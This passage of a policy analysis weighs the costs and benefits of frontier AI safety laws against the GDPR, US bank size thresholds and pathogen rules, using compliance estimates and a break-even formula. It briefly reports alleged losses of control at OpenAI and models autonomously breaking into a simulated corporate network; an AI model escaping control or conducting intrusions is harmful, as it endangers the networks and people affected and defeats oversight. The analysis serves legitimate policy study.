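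Legislators can also copy foreign laws, which Bradford treats as a second form of the Brussels effect. CSIS doubts that this explains why American and European frontier rules look alike. The threshold of 10^26 operations in the state laws came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which also gave the EU's negotiators a benchmark. Many of the same people then worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 before chairing a working group on the EU code, and Rishi Bommasani helped lead another working group while co-writing California's expert report. The same few developers also advised legislators in each place, and most of them already had safety frameworks of the kind the laws later required.

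## Whether the comparison with the GDPR holds

The GDPR's costs came from several separate design choices, though critics often treat the law as a single warning. A frontier AI law can include some of these choices without the others. The table compares the GDPR with the American state frontier laws and the EU AI Act's rules for systemic-risk models.

| Feature | GDPR | Frontier laws | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
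| Coverage | Almost every organisation in the EU, and many outside it | About a dozen developers for the heaviest duties | No |
| Relief for small firms | One duty lifted below 250 employees, with wide exceptions | In the states, most duties lifted below $500 million in revenue | No |
| Open-ended standards | "Appropriate" security measures | "Materially contribute", "foreseeable and material" | Yes |
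| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | $1 million to $3 million per violation in the states; €15 million or 3% of turnover in the EU | In the EU |
| Enforcement | National regulators, one of which leads each cross-border case | State attorneys general; the European Commission | Partly |
| Supply chains | Contracts must bind suppliers and their subcontractors | No similar duty in the state laws | Mostly not |

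### Who has to comply

The GDPR and rules for catastrophic AI risk differ most in how many organisations they cover. The GDPR applies to millions, because almost every employer holds personal data about its staff. In 2023, while EU negotiators were arguing over rules for foundation models, an open letter estimated that such rules would bind "fewer than 20 regulated entities in the world", compared with thousands of European firms that might use the models. Marcus quoted the letter in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos* and had signed it, as had Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. More recent estimates for the EU code and the Illinois law are no higher.

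The letter argued that putting duties on these large developers would spare the smaller firms that use their models. A second letter, to the German government, added that only developers know how they trained their models and what safeguards they built in. The GDPR, by contrast, gives each organisation its own duties, even if the organisation uses software it cannot inspect. The best-supported harm from the GDPR is the fall in American investment in young European firms that rely on personal data. A frontier law places no duties on such firms unless they train enormous models.

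The GDPR exempts small organisations from only one duty, keeping records of how they process data. Article 30(5) exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees unless their processing is likely to put people's rights at risk, is more than occasional, or includes sensitive data such as health or criminal records. Any one of these conditions is enough to restore the duty, according to the *Position Paper on the derogations from the obligation to maintain records* by Working Party 29, a group of Europe's data-protection regulators. A bakery with six employees processes their data every time it pays wages, which is more than occasional, so it must keep a record of that processing.

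SCL's legal commentary *Article 30 GDPR* raised the concern that this reading would deny the exemption to "99.99%" of smaller organisations. That figure is rhetorical, but the ICO, Britain's regulator, also calls the exemption "limited" in *Who needs to document their processing activities?*. According to the compliance firm Compliance & Risks, the European Commission has proposed raising the limit to 750 employees, and the member states have suggested 1,000. A higher limit would help little if the exceptions to the exemption stayed as wide.

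The record need not cost the bakery much, because it has to cover only processing that falls under an exception. Working Party 29 did not expect it to be a particularly heavy burden for many small organisations. But so many companies asked regulators what the exemption meant that the regulators had to publish an explanation. A small firm may spend more on finding out whether it is exempt than on keeping the record.

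The revenue test in the state frontier laws has no exceptions of this kind. A developer with $400 million in revenue knows that it doesn't have to write a safety framework, and this certainty makes the law cheaper to follow. But the state laws also exempt a small developer from most of their duties even if its model is dangerous, whereas the GDPR's exceptions exist to cover small organisations that pose a real risk.

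### Fines, regulators and suppliers

High fines make vague duties more expensive. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue sees a 10% chance that a regulator will reject its reading of a rule. The maximum fine under the GDPR would be $80 million, so the expected loss could reach $8 million, and the developer might spend millions on precautions that the law doesn't require. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation, so the expected loss from one violation is at most $100,000. The maximum fines under the EU's frontier rules are much closer to the GDPR's.

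Each EU country has its own data-protection regulator. The regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters usually leads cross-border cases, but regulators elsewhere can object, and a joint board settles disputes. Ireland's regulator, which leads for many American technology companies, proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for telling people too little about how it used their data. Other regulators objected, the board sided with them on key points, and the final fine, in 2021, was €225 million. When regulators disagree this much about one company, a start-up can hardly predict how they will treat its own case.

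The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models by giving the European Commission sole power to enforce the rules for these models. In the United States, the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois could interpret their nearly identical laws differently, but only about a dozen companies would have to follow the disagreement closely.

The GDPR also makes organizations pass duties on to their suppliers by contract. A clinic that uses an online booking service must have a contract governing how the service handles patients' data, and the service must impose the same duties on its own subcontractors. The state frontier laws don't require developers to impose such contracts on their customers. The AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models give technical information to firms that build on those models, so most of the paperwork stays with the developer.

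### How a narrow law could become a broad one

A law can reach further than its drafters expected without anyone amending it. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice applied the GDPR's predecessor, written in 1995, to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer. She had made a web page that mentioned her colleagues' hobbies and one colleague's injured foot. The court decided that this counted as processing personal data. As web use spread, the same rules came to apply to millions of other people and small organisations.

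Cheaper computing could bring more companies under frontier laws in a similar way. At the prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. If prices fell by 30% a year, it would cost about $23 million after five years. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in revenue could then afford to train a model of that size to manage stock and answer customers. If it did, it would count as a large frontier developer in California, even though its model would probably be far behind the frontier. The revenue test protects start-ups from being covered in this way, but not large companies in other industries.

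Most supermarkets would probably rent a model instead, so coverage might grow to dozens of companies or perhaps hundreds, far fewer than the millions the GDPR covers. Inflation would add a few more, because at 3% a year, $500 million in ten years would be worth about $372 million in today's money. Raising both thresholds periodically would prevent most of this growth, provided that legislators also had a way to cover efficient models that are dangerous.

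Legislators can also widen a law on purpose. The standards proposed for California in 2026, which the governor's office described as applying to "all AI developers", would be a much bigger step towards the GDPR than any fall in chip prices.

Vague wording can do harm in frontier AI laws too, but the harm depends on how strict the law is. Under SB 53, a developer is the first to decide whether its model could "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, and the penalty for getting it wrong is small, so the vagueness is more likely to reduce safety than to raise costs. If a law let officials halt a model, the same wording could make developers delay harmless releases.

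Rules written for companies that run models on their own servers fit open-weight developers badly, because these developers cannot monitor or recall the copies that people download. SB 53 partly allows for this by starting the deadline for reporting an incident only when the developer discovers it. A duty to monitor every user or shut down every copy would in effect ban developers from publishing the weights of covered models. If legislators want such a ban for the most dangerous models, they should say so and limit it to those models.

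A careless definition is a greater risk for firms that modify models. Suppose a hospital downloads a 70-billion-parameter model and trains it further on a billion tokens of medical notes, which takes about 4.2 × 10^20 operations. If the original training took 10^25, the hospital would have to use almost 8,000 times as much compute before it counted as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. SB 53 would not cover the hospital either. But a law that added the original developer's compute to the hospital's own could classify thousands of hospitals, banks and software companies as frontier developers. That mistake would bring a frontier law closer to the GDPR than any other drafting mistake described here.

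### US bank rules

American bank regulation is a closer match for frontier AI law than the GDPR is, because it puts the strictest duties on a few large firms whose failure could harm people who never dealt with them. After the financial crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required banks with more than $50 billion in assets to hold more capital and undergo regular stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Some other rules applied to banks with more than $10 billion.

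Some banks avoided growing past these thresholds. Before the act, about 15% of banks with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets crossed $10 billion and stayed above it for a year, compared with about 7% afterwards, according to the New York Fed's *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016). Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds also made fewer new loans and charged businesses more for them.

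Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used this behaviour to estimate what the rules cost. A bank that holds its assets at $49 billion gives up the profit from growing further, so the number of banks that do this shows how much they would pay to avoid the rules. The cost was equivalent to a tax of 0.41% on profits at the $10 billion line and another 0.11% at $50 billion. Banks earned about 1.6% of their assets a year, so the rules cost a bank with $50 billion in assets

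$50 billion × 1.6% × (0.41% + 0.11%) = $4.16 million a year

Alvero and colleagues tested the method on round numbers where no rules began, and it correctly found no cost. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher, which the researchers suspect was a way of lobbying for relief. Legislators should expect similar exaggeration from AI developers.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *TLDR Financial Threshholds* (2026) presents the $4.16 million as the cost of crossing the $50 billion line, but most of it comes from the rules that begin at $10 billion. Crossing $50 billion adds only about $880,000. Simulations by Alvero and colleagues suggest that the act increased the largest banks' market share, even though they faced the strictest rules, because medium-sized banks limited their growth and fewer small banks opened.

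NYU's *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted* reports that in 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion in two stages, by 67 votes to 31 in the Senate and 258 to 159 in the House. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* explains that the law still let the Federal Reserve apply most of these rules to individual banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. Regulators then introduced milder requirements, with steps at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion.

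The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) found that banks soon stopped clustering just below $50 billion and began to cluster below the new thresholds of $100 billion and, to a lesser extent, $250 billion. Banks grew past $50 billion at roughly twice the previous rate. Five banks still crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it. A series of small increases in requirements therefore seems to discourage growth less than one large increase.

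### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, was well above the old threshold but below the new one. Its assets had grown from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. About 94% of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, and many belonged to technology companies backed by the same kind of investor. When the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, according to the Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026).

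The Federal Reserve's own review, summarised in its *Key Takeaways*, partly blamed the looser rules. It concluded that stricter ones "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. It also found that supervisors had spotted problems but acted too slowly.

A later review by the consulting firm Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. Examiners thought it was personally safer to do nothing than to risk a mistake. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the review showed that the 2018 law had not caused these delays (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history".

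Starling's findings concern the delays, while the earlier review also criticized the lower capital and liquidity requirements, so the findings don't rule out harm from the 2018 law. According to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026), the Federal Reserve has not released Starling's full report, and the preliminary findings mostly assess three earlier government reviews. Both reviews found that supervisors were too slow, so a well-chosen threshold would not have been enough.

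Total assets were a poor measure of the risk at Silicon Valley Bank, which came mainly from its investments and its nervous, uninsured depositors. Revenue and training compute can be similarly poor measures of the risk from an AI developer. Officials need some power to bring a risky firm under the rules even if it falls below the threshold, as the Commission can do with AI models, and staff who are willing to use that power. They also need to act quickly when a firm grows. Silicon Valley Bank got a long transition period after it became large enough for stricter standards, and AI developers can grow much faster than it did.

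The bank also changed its own assumptions so that its risks looked smaller, much as a developer might raise a limit in its own safety framework just before a launch. Fixed minimum standards would make this harder in both industries.

### Rules on dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. No law prohibited this, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud for lying to the supplier. Congress responded with a short list of dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents, and from 1997 laboratories had to register before sending or receiving them. In *Pathogen Security*, Morse (2015), who helped design the system at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes what followed.

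Letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium, but no complete list existed, because only laboratories that had sent or received it since 1997 had to register. New laws then required anyone who possessed anthrax or another select agent to register and pass a background check. California's frontier AI law has a weakness similar to that of the earlier rules, since the state relies on developers to recognise that the law covers them.

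By the end of 2012 the rules covered just over 400 facilities. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared the number of scientific papers per $1 million of funding before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, as a control. The last column shows the relative changes, calculated with the method used in the GDPR studies.

| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million, before | After | Change relative to the control |
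|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | −73% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | −34% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | – |

According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*, the cost per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. Adjusting for the control reduces this to about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these figures may be too high because the study, as Morse notes, did not account for changes in the kind of research or the rising cost of animal experiments.

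The rules did not shrink the field. Government funding rose sharply after 2001, and so did the annual number of papers on both diseases. New scientists entered, though many did not stay. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had used research money to pay for security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. Yet 93.4% of investigators in a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

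It is harder to say how much the rules improved safety. Laboratories reported no thefts from 2004 to 2010 and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, but nobody knows how many thefts would have happened without them. People with some training can also find many of the listed germs in nature. The list also omits shorter pieces of dangerous genetic material because it covers only whole genomes, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

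A short list can therefore still burden the people it covers, especially if it applies the same rules to unequal dangers. A 2005 rule applied the same controls to every listed agent, which made work on the less dangerous ones needlessly difficult. The government later put 13 of the 65 agents in a stricter tier, with extra checks on staff and three physical barriers around the material. A frontier AI law could likewise require outside approval for models that have shown a dangerous ability and only disclosure for the rest.

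The pathogen rules also burdened the scientists who develop vaccines and treatments for these diseases. Their counterparts in AI are the outside researchers who test models for dangerous abilities and the security teams who use models to find software flaws. A law that restricts a model's release could let vetted researchers use it under supervision while officials decide whether to allow its public release.

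## Comparing the cost of narrow rules with the risk they reduce

The benefits of frontier AI laws are as hard to observe as those of the pathogen rules. The laws' costs are easier to estimate, although developers rarely publish what they spend on compliance and most figures come from governments, advocates or critics.

### What the duties cost

Official estimates of SB 53's costs cover the state's spending but not developers'. In August 2025, a fiscal analysis for the California Legislature reported that the state Justice Department expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, including eight staff. These figures were based on the attorney general receiving incident reports. The final law gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services, but a legislative analysis in September repeated the old figures.

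If New York's and Illinois's programmes also cost $2 million a year each, each of 12 large developers would pay about $167,000 a year in fees to each state. MultiState notes that California charges no such fee. A broad law can cost a government far more. California's State Water Resources Control Board said a bill on high-risk AI, AB 1018, could cost that agency alone millions, according to StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report*.

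The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, published the most detailed estimate of developers' costs, the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It covers the European Parliament's draft duties for general-purpose models, which predate the EU code. For the smallest models, it assumes that five extra people would spend three months testing each one, at San Francisco salaries. The assumed testing time rises by a third for every tenfold increase in training compute.

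| Training compute | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documentation and quality management | Total per model | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

The percentages in the last column look too low because The Future Society compared compliance costs with the price of buying all the chips and other hardware, almost €2 billion for the largest model, though a developer can use the same chips for many models. Renting the computing power for a run of that size would cost about $139 million at the prices used earlier, which raises the share from 0.07% to about 1%. The estimate also leaves out any loss from delayed releases.

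A critic of New York's RAISE Act also arrived at a low figure. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several language models to estimate the work needed to comply with a draft of the act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $150 an hour, the first year would cost about $160,000 to $420,000. Language models' estimates are weak evidence, and Rinehart considers the wide range a sign that the cost is unpredictable. But even the highest estimate is small for a company that trains frontier models, and the draft was stricter than the final law.

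Audits are harder to price, because Illinois will not require them until 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit first, which would add to the cost. The cost will also depend on how deep the audit goes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they can rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit that took ten specialists half a year, at $600,000 a year each, would cost $3 million.

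By The Future Society's estimate, a developer that released three of the largest models a year would spend about €4.2 million. Adding the audit, state fees, incident reports and other staff time brings the total to roughly $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for the smallest developer that counts as large. Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure from July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI, or $10 million every two hours or so.

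In *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, Gounardes and Bores (2025), the legislators who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that developers would not have signed the EU code voluntarily if duties of this kind were unworkable. Their argument proves less than they suggest, because a company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, judged even the draft's most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies.

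Opponents of SB 53 seem to have objected mainly to its wider reach and its penalties. In response, legislators dropped a requirement to hire auditors starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). CSIS notes that the remaining requirements were close to what leading developers already did.

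This keeps the added cost low, but it also limits the added safety. Anyone comparing costs with benefits has to measure both against what developers would do without the law.

### Releases and investment since January 2026

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and developers have kept releasing models quickly. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also released new leading models that month.

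Investment has also grown. Epoch AI estimates, from data up to mid-2026, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman ranks data-centre construction among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history.

These figures make it unlikely that SB 53 has done great damage, but they do not rule out smaller costs. European venture investment also kept growing after the GDPR took effect, but it fell relative to American investment. Frontier AI law has no similar comparison group, because nearly every leading developer sells its models in California. Comparing developers just above and below the $500 million threshold would not help much either, since there are only about a dozen large developers and they differ in many other ways.

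Comparing growth before and after the law would also be misleading. Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a slowdown that began before any state had a frontier law. If it had begun two years later, critics might have blamed SB 53.

Counting releases can also hide an expensive delay. Suppose each of ten developers earns $5 billion a year from its newest model, and the law delays each release by one week. Each developer loses about $96 million in revenue, and together they lose about $960 million. Nobody would notice a week's delay in a list of release dates, particularly when better methods and stronger competition are speeding up releases. Some of the delay in 2026 also had causes unrelated to the state laws, such as Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos.

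### The break-even test

A rule pays for itself if the harm it can be expected to prevent is worth more than its cost. That is true when

r > C / (p × H)

C is the rule's yearly cost, p is the yearly probability of a catastrophe without the rule, H is the harm the catastrophe would do, and r is the fraction of p that the rule removes. For example, a rule that cuts the probability from 1% to 0.8% has an r of 20%.

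The figures in the following examples are invented. Suppose a narrow rule covers ten developers and costs each of them $20 million a year, twice the rough estimate above, for a total of $200 million a year. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do $100 billion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. The rule must then remove more than 20% of the risk for its benefit to exceed its cost.

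Now suppose a broad rule covers 10,000 firms and costs each only $100,000. The total is $1 billion, so the reduction in catastrophic risk would not outweigh the cost even if the rule eliminated that risk. Its supporters must justify it by the other harms it prevents, such as discrimination. If it removed 5% of the catastrophic risk, worth $50 million, the other benefits would have to exceed $950 million a year, or $95,000 per firm.

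A narrow rule can also fail the test. If it delayed releases and this cost $1 billion a year in lost revenue, its total cost would be $1.2 billion and the required r would rise to 120%. Delays could therefore matter much more than paperwork. But lost revenue overstates the cost to society, because customers can use an older model while they wait. If the true loss were a quarter of the lost revenue, the total cost would be $450 million and the required r would be 45%.

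The answer also depends heavily on p and H. The table gives the required r without a delay and, in brackets, with a delay costing $1 billion. Where the figure is 100% or more, the rule's benefits cannot exceed its cost.

| Yearly probability | H = $10 billion | H = $100 billion | H = $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000% (12,000%) | 200% (1,200%) | 20% (120%) |
| 1% | 200% (1,200%) | 20% (120%) | 2% (12%) |
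| 10% | 20% (120%) | 2% (12%) | 0.2% (1.2%) |

For a disaster that does just $1 billion in damage, California's legal minimum, even a rule that removed all the risk would be worth its cost only if the yearly probability of such a disaster exceeded 20%. Unless disasters of that size are common, the case for frontier law therefore rests mainly on far larger ones.

In the test, r is the percentage reduction in total risk, including risk from developers the law does not cover. If covered developers account for 60% of the risk and the duties reduce their share by 30%, r is 18%, and the $200 million rule narrowly fails the test. As dangerous abilities spread to smaller developers, r falls even if the large ones comply perfectly.

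### How likely a catastrophe is

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network. They did so without human help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The first model to beat even the institute's small and weakly defended network was a preview of Mythos, that April.

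But the models ran without safeguards, and no defenders were trying to stop them. A setup error also gave them more initial access than the institute intended. The result shows that models can now do work that once required skilled attackers, but it does not establish the probability of a disaster. That also depends on how many people try, whether they can get an unrestricted model and how much damage a successful attack does. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a major attack, 10% of them get an unrestricted model, 20% of those break in and 2.5% of the break-ins cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these invented figures gives a yearly probability of about 1%. The institute's test is mainly evidence about the break-in rate. If better models doubled that rate to 40%, the yearly probability would double to about 2%.

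California alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI. None is known to have caused a catastrophe, but that record is too short to prove that the risk per case is very low. If each case had a 3.7% chance of ending in catastrophe, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through 80 independent cases without one. The true risk per case is probably much lower, since most of the cases may have been trivial.

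The break-even test can be applied to biological weapons using expert estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. At $10 million per death, 100,000 deaths would amount to $1 trillion in harm. The extra 1.2 percentage points of risk therefore represent an expected harm of $12 billion a year, and a $200 million rule would have to remove only 1.7% of that added risk to break even.

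Estimates for the worst outcomes depend more on personal judgment. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI above 10% within a decade, according to a September 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. A 10% risk over ten years averages about 1% a year, though most of it would come later because Hubinger considers current models low-risk. Other experts give very different numbers.

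### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics think p is small, or at least that nobody has shown otherwise. In a 2025 letter about the RAISE Act, the industry group Chamber of Progress said the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The institute's cyber results have since weakened that objection, at least for attacks on computer networks.

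Older evidence about weapons was often weaker than it sounded. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited an MIT exercise in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and a drug-design system that generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. But naming a pathogen or designing a molecule is far from making a weapon. Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. If a terrorist could have found the same help in a library, the model adds little risk.

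Rinehart makes a different argument, which concerns r. The real danger, Rinehart argues, is access to the ingredients of weapons, and making models behave well prevents accidents better than it stops determined criminals. This is a good argument for controlling dangerous materials, and the biosecurity specialists' answers partly support it. They thought safeguards on AI models together with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders could cut the yearly risk from 1.5% to 0.4%, though the estimate does not show how much of that reduction would come from the models' safeguards. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no rare materials.

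### Working without a known probability

A legislator who does not know p can instead calculate how high it must be for a rule to be worth its cost. A rule that costs $200 million and removes 10% of the risk of a $100 billion disaster is worthwhile if p exceeds 2% a year. Judging whether p is above or below 2% is easier than choosing an exact figure, and people with quite different estimates may agree on the answer.

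Extreme losses cause a different problem, because almost any rule then passes a cost-benefit test, including a wasteful one. If all eight billion people died, the harm at $10 million each would be $80 quadrillion. With p at 1%, a $200 million rule would be worth its cost if it removed one four-millionth of the risk, and a rule costing $100 billion a year would be worth it if it removed one eight-thousandth. Nobody could measure such small reductions. A rule that increased the risk by the same tiny fraction, perhaps by moving research to less careful developers, would do equal harm. With losses this large, it is more useful to compare how much risk different rules remove for the same money.

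Nobody has measured r for any frontier law. One way to estimate it is to multiply the probabilities of the steps it depends on. Suppose a disclosure law has a 30% chance of revealing a dangerous problem in time, a 50% chance that someone then acts, and an 80% chance that the action works. These invented figures give an r of 12%, so the law in the earlier example would prevent $120 million of expected harm at a cost of $200 million. If audits doubled the chance of finding the problem, r would rise to 24%. At $3 million per developer, the law would then prevent $240 million of expected harm at a cost of $230 million, so adding audits would make it worth its cost.

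Brundage and colleagues point out that published documents alone cannot show whether a developer's claims are true, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and outsiders need expertise to interpret them. This is a reason to expect audits to find more. Some of the paper's contributors come from organisations that assess AI companies and would gain work from an audit requirement, but the point about confidential information is sound.

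### The value of finding out

Disclosure can also justify its cost by improving later decisions, even if it doesn't prevent a disaster itself. Legislators deciding whether to act early or wait for proof can use the information disclosed, and Bommasani and colleagues favoured policies that generate such evidence.

Suppose officials think the yearly probability of a $100 billion disaster is equally likely to be 5% or 0.2%. They are considering a heavy rule that would halve the risk at a cost of $1.2 billion a year. If the probability is 5%, the rule prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm, for a net gain of $1.3 billion. If it is 0.2%, the rule prevents only $100 million, for a net loss of $1.1 billion. Without knowing which is true, officials would adopt the rule, since it gains $100 million on average. If they knew, they would adopt it only when the probability was 5%, and the average gain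 would be $650 million.

Knowing the answer is therefore worth $550 million a year in this example. Even if r were zero, a disclosure law costing $200 million would be worth its cost if it had a better than 36% chance of settling the question. The information has no value if officials would make the same decision whatever they learned, or if it never reaches them. An event like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not have to report under SB 53, should change an estimate of p. At the earlier figure of $9,000 per incident, reporting 1,000 more incidents a year would cost $9 million, which would be worth paying if it raised the chance of settling the question by about two percentage points.
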